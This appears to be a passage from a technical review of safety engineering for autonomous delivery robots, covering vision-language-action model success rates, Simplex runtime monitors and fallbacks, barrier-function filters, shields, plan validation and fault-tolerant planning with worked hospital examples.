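- Its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 percent, as the company's charts show in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.
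- *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports an average of 78.8 percent on four tasks with real robots, compared with 65.0 percent for π0.5.

None of these figures measures how often robots fail dangerously, since a failure can be harmless, as when a robot leaves a car part in its bin. The tests by Nguyen and colleagues give one indication of danger, because operators could stop a test that risked damage. The operators stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on opening a drawer after one trial, and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine.

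### Broader training and readable steps

There is a reasonable case that the new designs will eventually be safer than the old ones. A hand-written domain model covers only what its author thought of, whereas a model trained on data from many places may cope with situations nobody anticipated. π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on an industrial robot, although its training data included no folding on that robot. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional examples with varied scenes, its success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent overall, and from 55.6 to 92.8 percent in tests with changed cameras.

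The gain depends on which examples developers add. In the same experiment, success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 with randomly selected disturbances, its average fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.8 percent. It rose to 76.6 percent when they concentrated on the most harmful disturbances and also trained against errors in the movements. Fei and colleagues generated their additional examples with the same process as their tests, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of changes nobody has thought of.

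Very large training sets also make it harder to test how a robot handles unfamiliar situations, because testers can't easily tell which tasks are new to it. With step-by-step coaching, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the company presented as evidence that the model can combine skills in new ways. The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle in it. The company concedes that, with so much data, it can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

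Google says Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes 43 percent more tasks safely near people, according to kv.by. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for a hospital, but without the starting rate we cannot tell how many tasks remain unsafe.

The other argument for the new designs is that people can read their intermediate steps. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Gemini Robotics 1.5 thinks before it acts and shows its process, which makes its work more transparent. π0.7 can receive each step as a sentence, along with a generated picture of the intended result. If the step were "pick up the rack with the blue label", a nurse who didn't know PDDL could notice the mistake before the arm moved.

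Instructions that require some thought may also need separate steps. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 95 percent of attempts when the instruction named the object. When it had to work out which object would fix a mug, or which was the smallest, it failed all 40 times, while two other systems succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts. If a language model first turned "something to fix a mug" into "the glue", π0.5 would receive an instruction that names the object, which it handles well, and a person or program could check the translation.

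A robot's written steps predict its movements only if the movements follow the text. In the soup experiment they did not. A nurse who read "pick up the tomato sauce" would have approved a correct step, and the robot would then have reached for the soup. Developers can test for this by changing the sentence while keeping the scene the same. Until a model passes such tests reliably, its written steps are useful for catching misunderstandings but are weak evidence of what the arm will do.

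Zheng and colleagues recommend an explicit list of objects, which would restore one of the missing products. They also recommend marking what is unknown in the list, so that the software acting on it can slow the robot down when perception is uncertain. The developer may have to give up some of the flexibility that made a VLA attractive, because the robot can act only on what the list can express.

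### The argument for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues accept that developers will use large models throughout the robot and argue, by ruling out the alternatives, that this makes separate safety modules necessary. They distinguish three requirements: the robot must respect physical limits such as distance and force, its decisions must make sense in context, and people must find its behaviour predictable.

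Training the model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but it does not stop the robot from acting on the mistakes the model still makes. A physical filter can prevent a collision but cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous. A language model that reviews plans might detect this, but it may hallucinate and cannot guarantee that the movement is safe. A single network trained to do all of this would have few catastrophes to learn from, because they are rare in real data.

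One proposal is to add two checks that the robot cannot bypass. A decision gate reviews each plan before the robot starts, and an action gate limits the commands just before they reach the motors. The gates should not share parameters or training objectives with the model they check, and engineers should be able to test and replace each gate separately.

The gates also have to work together. In Kim and colleagues' example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate rejects the plan, the robot freezes while holding the pan. The decision gate can instead let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

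The argument is convincing as a criticism of relying on any one protection, and the low success rates in unfamiliar places support it. But Kim and colleagues don't establish that guardrails are "necessary", since they present examples rather than experiments, and a future model might be reliable enough for some harmless jobs without one. They also acknowledge that a decision gate built on a large model may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the model it checks, and may be too slow.

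The action gate is easier to verify than the decision gate. Engineers can write its limits as distances, speeds and forces, so they can test it or prove it correct much as they would the fire-door comparison. The decision gate has to evaluate open-ended plans in open-ended situations, and if it uses a language model to do so, it is as hard to verify as the planner it checks.

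## Monitors that hand control to a verified fallback

Kim and colleagues' action gate resembles the Simplex architecture, which control engineers have used for more than twenty years. Simplex combines an unverified controller that does the job well, a simpler verified fallback controller that keeps the robot safe, and a monitor that switches between them. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

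The design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which can both be small. The unverified controller can be a planner, a vision-language-action model or another company's product.

### What happens at each check

Suppose the hospital buys a faster delivery robot for its long service corridors. It travels at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and can brake at 2. Its monitor runs a check every 0.1 seconds. (These figures are invented.) Each check has four steps:

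1. The unverified controller proposes an action, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot could be at the next check, and how fast it could be moving.
3. The switch compares the prediction with the safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the robot safe. If the predicted state is inside the envelope, the proposed action goes to the motors.
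4. If not, the fallback acts, in this case by braking as hard as it can.

At each check, the monitor allows the proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe after that action runs until the next check. Checking only whether the robot is safe at the moment would not be enough, because a robot half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

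This rule is an invariant, a condition that holds at every check. Suppose it holds when the robot sets off. If a check succeeds, the fallback will still be able to keep the robot safe at the next one. If a check fails, the fallback takes over immediately, and the previous check has already established that it can keep the robot safe. The robot therefore never reaches a state that the fallback cannot handle, whatever the planner proposes.

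For the corridor, let *v* be the robot's speed, *T* the time between checks, *a* its maximum acceleration and *b* its braking deceleration. In the worst case the robot accelerates until the next check. It then covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*, from which it needs another (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) to stop. It may continue only if the free distance *d* ahead satisfies

*d* > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

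With the robot's figures, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.005 + 1.10, or about 1.31 metres.

This calculation ignores the planner's proposal and assumes the worst action the motors can perform, so the hospital could replace the planner without changing the monitor. A monitor that uses the proposal can be a little less cautious. If the planner proposes a constant 2 metres per second, the robot needs only 1.2 metres. The guarantee then also depends on the motors following the proposal accurately.

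### When the fallback starts late

The rule above assumes that the fallback starts braking as soon as a check fails. On a real computer, the monitor and the fallback are separate programs that take turns, so the fallback may have to wait. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a programming framework for robots with run-time assurance, allows for this delay. Its monitor looks two intervals ahead instead of one, which gives the fallback a full interval to start. For the delivery robot, this raises the required distance from 1.31 to 1.63 metres.

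They proved that a robot with such a monitor always stays within its safe envelope, provided that the fallback never leaves the envelope by itself and every program runs on schedule. The proof's only assumption about the unverified controller is that engineers know the full range of commands it can send.

The researchers then tested the framework on a simulated drone that patrolled a small city. The task was easier than a real patrol because the obstacles were stationary and already mapped, there was no wind, and the drone had reliable information about its position. It flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. A fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In all 34 cases, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer had not run the fallback in time.

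The crashes do not contradict the proof, because it assumes that the programs run on schedule, and they did not. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

To address this problem, Nesti and colleagues split one computer board into two isolated parts, so that a neural network on one part cannot delay the monitor and fallback on the other. One of their test machines balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. Its monitor and fallback run on a real-time operating system. The monitor also treats a late answer from the network as a failure and switches to the fallback. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, 0.02 milliseconds under the deadline.

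### Returning control to the planner

The planner must eventually get control back, because a delivery robot that stopped for every trolley and then waited for a technician would be of little use.

The braking rule is a poor guide to when control should return to the planner. For a stationary robot, the formula requires a free distance of less than a centimetre. A robot that had stopped 20 centimetres behind a trolley would therefore return control to its planner immediately, creep forward, brake and repeat this until it almost touched the trolley. Engineers call such rapid switching "chattering".

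The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. In SOTER, the unverified controller gets control back only in a smaller region inside the safe envelope, from which no action can take the robot out of the envelope within two intervals. The fallback must also be able to reach this region, or the robot could stay safe but never resume its task. For example, the drone's battery monitor makes it land when the remaining charge might not cover the worst possible consumption before the switch plus the landing, and does not return control until the battery is more than 85 percent full.

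The pendulum's monitor works similarly. It calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe envelope. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. On the researchers' other test machine, a wheeled rover, a person has to confirm every emergency stop before the neural network can drive again. Requiring confirmation makes sense after an unexpected stop, but a hospital would need staff to provide it.

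Recovery can also be too slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallbacks that have to return a system to its normal operating range by a deadline. In their simulation of aircraft pitch control, the slowest suitable fallback they found ran every 300 milliseconds when the deadline was 2.5 seconds, and every 120 milliseconds when it was 1 second. A tighter deadline may therefore require more computing time, which the fallback may have to share with the planner.

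### A correct monitor with a wrong assumption

The delivery robot needs 1.31 metres to stop if its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared. On a freshly mopped floor, they may slow it at only 1 metre per second squared. The robot then needs 2.41 metres, but the monitor still uses 1.31. If there is an obstacle 1.4 metres ahead, the monitor lets the robot continue. A tenth of a second later the distance is 1.2 metres, so the check fails and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the robot still hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second.

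The monitor, the switch and the fallback all worked as their designers intended. The fault is the value of *b*, just as the fault in the domain model was the seven-second crossing. (The free distance can be wrong too, for example if the planner and the monitor rely on the same dirty sensor.)

The supplier could assume the worst floor everywhere and set *b* to 1. The robot would then be slower on dry floors too. With 1.31 metres free, it could travel at only 1.42 metres per second instead of 2. Alternatively, the supplier could keep the less cautious assumption and monitor whether it holds.

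Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, designed such a monitor for a simulated service robot that makes deliveries. The robot drives along a lane towards an obstacle that is moving towards it. It detects a danger of collision when the distance between them falls to

robot's speed × braking time + obstacle's assumed top speed × braking time + a buffer

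The researchers modelled the robot and the obstacle in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. They set out to verify that the robot has stopped whenever an obstacle is in the next position in its lane. This is "passive safety", which means that the robot never drives into anybody, although somebody may still walk into it.

The property holds if the obstacle is no faster than the robot assumes; otherwise, the robot brakes too late. A monitor therefore compares observed obstacle speeds with the assumed maximum while the robot operates. In the paper's example, the robot assumes a maximum of 0.2 and was verified in an environment where obstacles stay below 0.15. When an obstacle moves at 0.25, the monitor reports that the assumption is wrong and the robot stops.

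Such a warning can come too late. Suppose somebody is walking towards the delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot may need 1.15 seconds to reach the next check and brake to a halt, and the person covers 1.73 metres in that time, so the required distance is 3.03 metres. For somebody running at 3 metres per second, it is 4.76 metres. If the person starts running 4 metres away, the robot will still be moving when they meet, even if the monitor detects the change immediately. Braking still makes the collision less severe.

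The wet floor is harder to monitor than a running person. The robot can measure a person's speed from a distance, but it can measure its own braking only by braking, and gentle braking reveals little about an emergency stop. A hard braking test at the start of every trip could miss a mopped patch further along.

### Confidence in several assumptions

Proofs about a moving robot usually depend on several assumptions, some of which the robot may be able to observe only indirectly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) propose a method for such cases in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Engineers first verify the system and write a logical formula that states which assumptions are sufficient for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine the estimates in a way that suits the formula.

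The estimates have to be calibrated. When a monitor reports 90 percent confidence that the floor is dry, the floor should be dry about 90 percent of the time. An estimate that is too low is safer than one that is too high, because it causes a false alarm rather than a missed one.

Suppose the delivery robot is 90 percent confident that the floor is dry and 95 percent confident that nobody nearby will exceed the assumed speed. If its safety proof depends on both assumptions, it can estimate the probability that both hold by multiplying the two figures, which gives 85.5 percent. The product is exact only if the assumptions are independent, but a fire alarm might turn on the sprinklers and also make people run. The error here cannot be large, because the true probability must lie between 85 and 90 percent however the assumptions are related. With ten assumptions at 90 percent each, the true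 probability could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on an underwater vehicle and a "mountain car", both with neural-network controllers. The mountain car is a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The combined estimates were better calibrated than those of the individual monitors, and they predicted safety violations. Data on how the monitors and assumptions were related could improve the predictions further.

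The researchers' theoretical guarantees require that a violated assumption usually leads to a failure, which is not always true. For example, a wet floor violates the braking assumption even in an empty corridor, where the robot has nothing to hit. A robot that stopped whenever its confidence fell would stop there unnecessarily, so engineers have to state the assumptions narrowly enough that violating them usually leads to a failure.

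### Safety margins found by experiment

Some errors in the assumptions are hard to monitor. For example, the equations engineers use to calculate the safe envelope often omit wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Recent experiments show that these omissions can have a large effect.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that might deliver parcels along pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The system's two fallbacks are versions of a simple program that steers towards a point further along the path. One drives at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5, and the slower one can recover from more situations. The researchers calculated in advance the positions and headings from which each fallback could return to the path without straying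 more than 1 metre from it, which took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. The monitor then only has to look up whether the predicted state is one of these, which takes 0.03 milliseconds on average.

They first simulated the robot with the same equations as in the calculation, and reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs.

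The result was very different in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, and worse still on the real robot. These are the largest deviations from circular paths when the researchers injected faults:

| Steps the monitor looks ahead | Time | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
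| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real robot went more than 11 metres off course under a monitor that was mathematically guaranteed to keep it within 1 metre. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch to the fallback earlier, which compensates for whatever the equations omit. But the researchers chose to look fifteen steps ahead by trial and error, so the original guarantee does not cover that setting. The evidence for it is statistical, with no violations in 70 takeovers, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 4 percent. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the calculation, which would be a better solution if the calculation remains manageable.

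The simulation also slightly overstated how well ten steps would work. The real robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers when it could switch between the two fallbacks. This combination had looked best in the first simulation, where it let the unverified controller stray a little further before intervening.

The researchers then let a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drive the robot around an urban test track. In three runs with a look-ahead of twelve steps, a fallback took over once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. These figures exclude takeovers that jumps in the path data caused at the start and end of the route. The result is encouraging, but three successful runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

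Nesti and colleagues, by contrast, left the prediction out of their pendulum monitor. It checks only whether the current state is inside the envelope, so a single bad command could, in principle, take the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They justify this choice by the short time available and their deliberately small estimate of the envelope, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They still advise other designers to take the prediction into account.

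The rover's monitor uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to obstacles. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 metre per second in a middle zone, and it stops the rover in the innermost zone. The researchers determined these values by experiment instead of calculating an envelope, because the wheels slid on the smooth corridor floor. They confirmed the values by driving the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The margin in these tests reflects how slippery that floor actually was, which a calculation might have missed, but a different floor would require new tests.

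### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the unverified controller completely, even if its proposal is only slightly too fast. A safety filter leaves the controller in charge and changes its action as little as possible. Many filters use a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every state. In the form that Adhikary and Dey use, *B* is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and the robot's actions must satisfy

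d*B*/d*t* ≤ −*αB*

where *α* is a positive constant. (Many textbooks reverse the signs.) In the safe region the right-hand side is positive, so *B* may rise, but it has to rise more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not rise at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region cannot leave it.

For example, the delivery robot might have to stay half a metre away from a stationary obstacle. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *B* can be 0.5 − *d*. As the robot approaches at speed *v*, *B* rises at the rate *v*, and the condition becomes

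*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5)

With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres. If the planner requests 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second. A Simplex monitor would have either accepted the request or handed control to the fallback.

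The condition is useful only if the robot can brake hard enough to meet it, which means decelerating at *α* times its speed. At 2 metres per second, *α* = 1 requires 2 metres per second squared, the most its brakes can deliver on a dry floor. *α* = 2 would let the robot approach faster but require 4 metres per second squared, which its brakes cannot deliver, so the filter would have no permitted action to choose. Jäger and colleagues list this problem among their reasons for preferring Simplex. They also point out that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the filter on and off repeatedly, and that finding the smallest sufficient change may take too long if the robot's equations of motion are complicated.

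Another option is to blend the planner's commands with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the robot approaches danger. This produces smoother movements, but the commands can cancel out. If the planner steers left around a trolley and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into it.

### Shields for discrete choices

A shield applies the same invariant to a planner's discrete choices, such as which room to visit next. It removes every action that could lead to a situation with no safe way out, and the planner chooses freely among the rest.

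Suppose the delivery robot uses 3 units of charge to get from the ward to the laboratory, 4 from the laboratory to its charger, and 2 from the ward to the charger. It is in the ward with 6 units left. It could reach the laboratory, but it would arrive with 3 units, one too few to get to the charger. The shield therefore removes the trip to the laboratory from the options and leaves the trip to the charger.

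Engineers can calculate such a shield by working backwards. They mark every state in which the battery is empty away from the charger. Then they mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until they find no more. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. The method is exact for a finite model, but the number of states grows quickly. Fifty places and 100 levels of charge give 5,000 states, and ten doors that can each be open or closed raise this to about 5 million. A shield also depends on its model, just as a planner does. If an elevator is out of order and the detour to the charger uses 6 units of charge, the robot can run out of power even though the shield allowed every step.

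### Several monitors on one robot

Robots usually need more than one kind of protection. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version of the framework for a widely used robot operating system, includes a simulation of two delivery robots with three monitors each. The battery monitor sends a robot to its charging station when its charge may not last the next stretch. The geofence monitor skips destinations outside the permitted area, much as a shield would. The collision monitor makes one robot wait when both are heading for the same place.

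These fallbacks can conflict. If a robot with a low battery meets the other robot, the battery fallback is to drive to the charger, but the collision fallback is to wait. The developers set a fixed priority order by hand, with collisions first, then the geofence, then the battery. This order makes sense because a collision is the most urgent danger, but it weakens the battery guarantee, since a robot that waits long enough will run out of charge.

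Desai and colleagues proved that each protected component keeps its guarantees when combined with others, if the components control different outputs. Their drone had three such components, which followed its route, managed its battery and planned its path. The delivery robots' three fallbacks all steer the same wheels, so the proof does not cover conflicts between them. Both SOTER papers leave a systematic way to coordinate monitors to future work.

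### The price of caution

Every margin slows the robot or makes it stop more often. Desai and colleagues measured the slowdown by flying a drone on a short course around four points. With only the unverified controller, the drone took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with only the verified fallback and 14 with the monitor switching between the two. On the long simulated patrol, which had fewer difficult manoeuvres, the unverified controller was in charge more than 96 percent of the time.

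How often the delivery robot brakes unnecessarily depends partly on how often its monitor can run. If the monitor checked every half second instead of every tenth of a second, the required distance would rise from 1.31 to 2.69 metres. In a busy corridor, the robot would then spend much of its time braking for people who were in no danger. A faster computer could make the robot both quicker and safer by letting the monitor check more often.

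Designers are also under pressure to reduce the margins. Nesti and colleagues tested their rover in a corridor only about 2 metres wide, where generous side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They therefore made the side zones smaller than the tests at top speed would have justified. They considered this safe because the neural network never requests more than 1 metre per second, but the network is the unverified controller, which the architecture is supposed to treat as untrustworthy. In a simulated attack that could also represent a software fault, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swayed from side to side and repeatedly entered the zones. The monitor limited its speed and it reached the end of the corridor, but one successful run is weak evidence that the smaller zones would always be enough.

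## Checking plans and keeping a second planner

A collision monitor can approve every movement of a delivery robot even though the robot will miss its deadline. Suppose blood samples have to reach the laboratory within 30 minutes. After 18 minutes the robot is 9 minutes away, but its planner sends it to collect a parcel first, which adds 5 minutes. The samples will arrive after 32 minutes. The robot keeps a safe distance from everybody, so its collision monitor never intervenes.

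Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors against faults of this kind in a driving simulator. A car had to pass several checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. The researchers injected faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up too much of the budget. They ran 108 faulty missions with each monitor:

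| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a restricted zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The monitor in the last row predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead, before the car carries it out. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. Without prediction, the mission monitor detected many faults but usually too late to save the mission. Predicting one step ahead raised the success rate to only 52 percent. Predicting four steps ahead raised it to 72 percent, and longer predictions hardly helped. In a smaller test of 36 missions, a neural network issued the commands, and the monitor raised its success rate from 28 to 75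 percent.

These results come only from simulation, and the researchers injected the same three kinds of fault that the monitor checks for. The monitor would probably do worse against faults nobody had listed. In missions without faults, it rejected between 1 and 11 percent of good commands, depending on how far it looked ahead, although these figures appear to come from only six missions per setting.

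More than a quarter of the faulty missions still failed with the best monitor. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failures, and the fallback had taken over in all of them. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, but does not return it to a missed checkpoint. Tsai and Hariri mostly blame this weak fallback, although detection was late or absent in 9 cases. The car also failed on driving safety in 24 cases.

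### Stepping through a plan

If the planner returns a complete plan, a program called a plan validator can check all of it before the robot moves. The validator starts from the present state and goes through the actions in order, checking whether each action's conditions hold and then updating the state with its effects. At the end, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

For a simple example, suppose a single fire door separates the ward from the laboratory. The robot and the samples are in the ward, the door is closed and the battery is at 80 percent. The goal is to have the samples in the laboratory, and the robot receives this plan:

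1. Load the samples in the ward.
2. Cross the fire door to the laboratory.
3. Unload the samples in the laboratory.

Loading requires the robot and the samples to be in the same place. They are, so the validator replaces "samples in the ward" with "samples on the robot" in its list of facts. Crossing requires the robot to be in the ward with more than 10 percent charge, and an open door between the two places. The door is closed, and loading the samples did not open it, so the validator rejects the plan and reports that step 2 needs an open door.

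A correct planner would never have produced this plan, because it applies the same conditions during its search. A validator that uses the planner's own domain model is useful mainly when the search has a bug, the situation has changed since planning, or the plan came from another source, such as a language model.

Suppose the planner now opens the door before step 2. The door stays open for 12 seconds. The crossing starts 1 second after the door opens and, according to the domain model, takes 7 seconds. Every condition holds and the samples reach the laboratory, so the validator accepts the plan. In a busy corridor the robot will still block the door, because the validator used the same wrong crossing time as the planner.

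### Problems written by a language model

A validator is particularly useful for robots that take spoken instructions, because language models often produce plausible plans that break a condition. The validator can check such a plan only if an engineer has written down the conditions and effects of each skill. Once that domain model exists, the language model doesn't have to plan. It can translate the nurse's request into a formal problem (the objects, the initial state and the goal), and a conventional planner can search for a plan.

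*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A validator checks that the problem is well formed, and a planner tries to solve it. If either step fails, the language model receives the error message and makes a small correction, for up to five rounds. In one example, the model describes a package, a truck and a destination but leaves out the road between two of the places. The truck cannot move, so the planner finds no plan. The error message points to the missing connection, and the model adds it.

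The researchers compared their system, which uses a small language model, with larger models that wrote the plans directly. These are the shares of problems for which each produced a working plan:

| System | Package delivery | Air travel | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6 alone | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5 alone | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
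| Small model with a planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the small model, because only that model had a planner to do the search. They had also trained it on problems like the first two. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better on their own. The tests used only symbolic puzzles, with no real or simulated robot.

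Most of the improvement came from training the small model. Before training, the planner could solve 9.7 percent of the well-formed problems the model wrote. Training raised this to 80.1 percent, and the error messages added another 0.6 percentage points.

A problem that the planner can solve may still be the wrong problem. If the language model writes the goal as "robot in the laboratory" instead of "samples in the laboratory", the planner will find a valid plan and the robot will arrive without the samples. The repair loop could also introduce a fault. If the model correctly leaves out a corridor that is closed for cleaning, and no other route exists, the planner will find no plan. The model may then add the corridor to make the problem solvable. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but neither the validator nor the planner can check whether it does.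 They therefore also compared the finished problems with reference versions, and on average the two shared about 83 percent of their facts. A hospital could not make this comparison for a request that a nurse has just made, because it would have no reference version.

### A planner with a different model

When a check rejects a plan, the robot needs another course of action. Braking is a poor response to a late delivery, and running the same planner again may produce the same bad plan. One solution is to keep a second planner that uses a different domain model.

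The idea comes from the "recovery block", a technique that software engineers developed in the 1970s. As Powell, Arlat and colleagues describe it in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, a recovery block runs one version of a program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, a differently written version runs instead, and so on until a result passes or no versions remain.

The Airbus A320 airliner uses a related design. Each of its flight control computers runs two different programs on the same inputs and disconnects its own output if the results diverge. Another computer then takes over. The aircraft has two types of these computers, from different manufacturers, so four different programs can control its pitch.

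Comparing outputs in this way works for flight control because two correct programs should move the elevator (a control surface on the tail) by nearly the same amount. It does not work for planners, because one may send the delivery robot along the north corridor and another along the south, and both plans may be fine. A fault-tolerant planner therefore needs tests that can check a plan on its own.

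Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a robotics and computing laboratory in Toulouse, built such a planner and added it to the software of an existing robot. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007), in *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots*, presented the design, which targets faults in domain models and heuristics. The later article *Fault tolerant planning* describes four complementary mechanisms for detecting planning errors. On the delivery robot, four such mechanisms might be:

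- A timer that raises an alarm if the planner has not returned a plan within 30 seconds, for example because its heuristic keeps leading the search to a locked door.
- A validator that checks the plan before the robot starts.
- A check on each action, which raises an alarm if the robot has not finished crossing the door when it should have.
- A check on the goal, which raises an alarm if the plan has ended but the samples are still on the robot.

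After an alarm, a planner with a differently written model takes over. This could help the robot stuck in the doorway, because the first planner's domain model doesn't include the doorway as a location. Another engineer might have made the doorway a separate location, with one action for entering it and another for leaving it in either direction. A planner with that model could make the robot back out.

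The Toulouse researchers tested their planner by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into the domain models and then running missions. For the delivery robot, an engineer might change a duration, delete the battery condition or remove the connection between two corridors. The researchers used the real robot software with simulated hardware, and they report that the mechanisms greatly improved reliability without significantly affecting performance.

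Fault injection makes such experiments practical because researchers don't have to wait for a rare natural fault. But the results depend on how closely the injected faults resemble developers' real mistakes. Deleting a condition from one model leaves the other intact, whereas a real misunderstanding about the building could affect both. The amount of risk such a design removes depends heavily on how independently the separately written versions fail.

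In 2007, the researchers also concluded that further improvement would require checking that plans were valid before executing them, which their prototype did not yet do. If a planner detects a mistake only when an action fails, the robot may already be blocking a fire door.

A validator could also check the first planner's plan against a second domain model, which can reveal errors that a check against the first model would miss. Suppose the second engineer timed the crossing during visiting hours and wrote down 20 seconds. Because the door stays open for only 12 seconds, the validator would reject the plan before the robot moved.

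The disadvantage is that a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. If the second engineer had written 20 seconds for a wide corridor where the robot never slows down, the validator would reject good plans. The robot would then need a rule for disagreements, such as preferring the more cautious model or asking a person. According to Powell and colleagues, recovery blocks fail mainly when two versions have related faults, or when a version and the acceptance test do. The validator would fail in this way if both models contained the seven-second crossing.

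Writing everything twice is also expensive. Powell and colleagues cite a study of a fault-tolerant system in real use, in which the extra versions added 42 to 71 percent to the development cost, not counting the requirements. A second domain model should cost less than a second program, because both models can run on the same planning engine. But a bug in that engine could then affect both planners.

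Data diversity takes even less effort. It runs the same program again on a slightly altered input to try to avoid the rare conditions that made it fail. The delivery robot could ask its planner for a plan that starts a minute later. Changing the start time might have helped the Remote Agent, whose planner could not find a plan for about 0.5 percent of possible start times. It would not help with the fire door, because the crossing takes seven seconds in the model whatever the start time.

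### Rules that a finite record can settle

A plan can also become invalid while the robot is carrying it out. Ferrando and Cardoso's *RVPLAN* attributes this to either a mistake in the model or a change in the environment before or during execution. Monitors can detect both by checking the plan's assumptions as the robot works.

The monitor can work backwards from the goal to decide what to check. Once the robot has loaded the samples, the rest of the plan requires the samples to stay on the robot, the door to open and the battery to hold enough charge. If a nurse removes the samples, the monitor can raise an alarm in the ward instead of letting the robot travel to the laboratory without them. It can ignore a door locking on another floor, because no remaining action depends on that door.

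Other rules apply to the whole mission, such as "never enter the isolation ward" or "eventually return to the dock". Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, explain how a monitor evaluates such a rule. After each event, it gives one of three verdicts:

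- *satisfied*, if every possible continuation would satisfy the rule
- *violated*, if every possible continuation would violate it
- *undecided*, in all other cases

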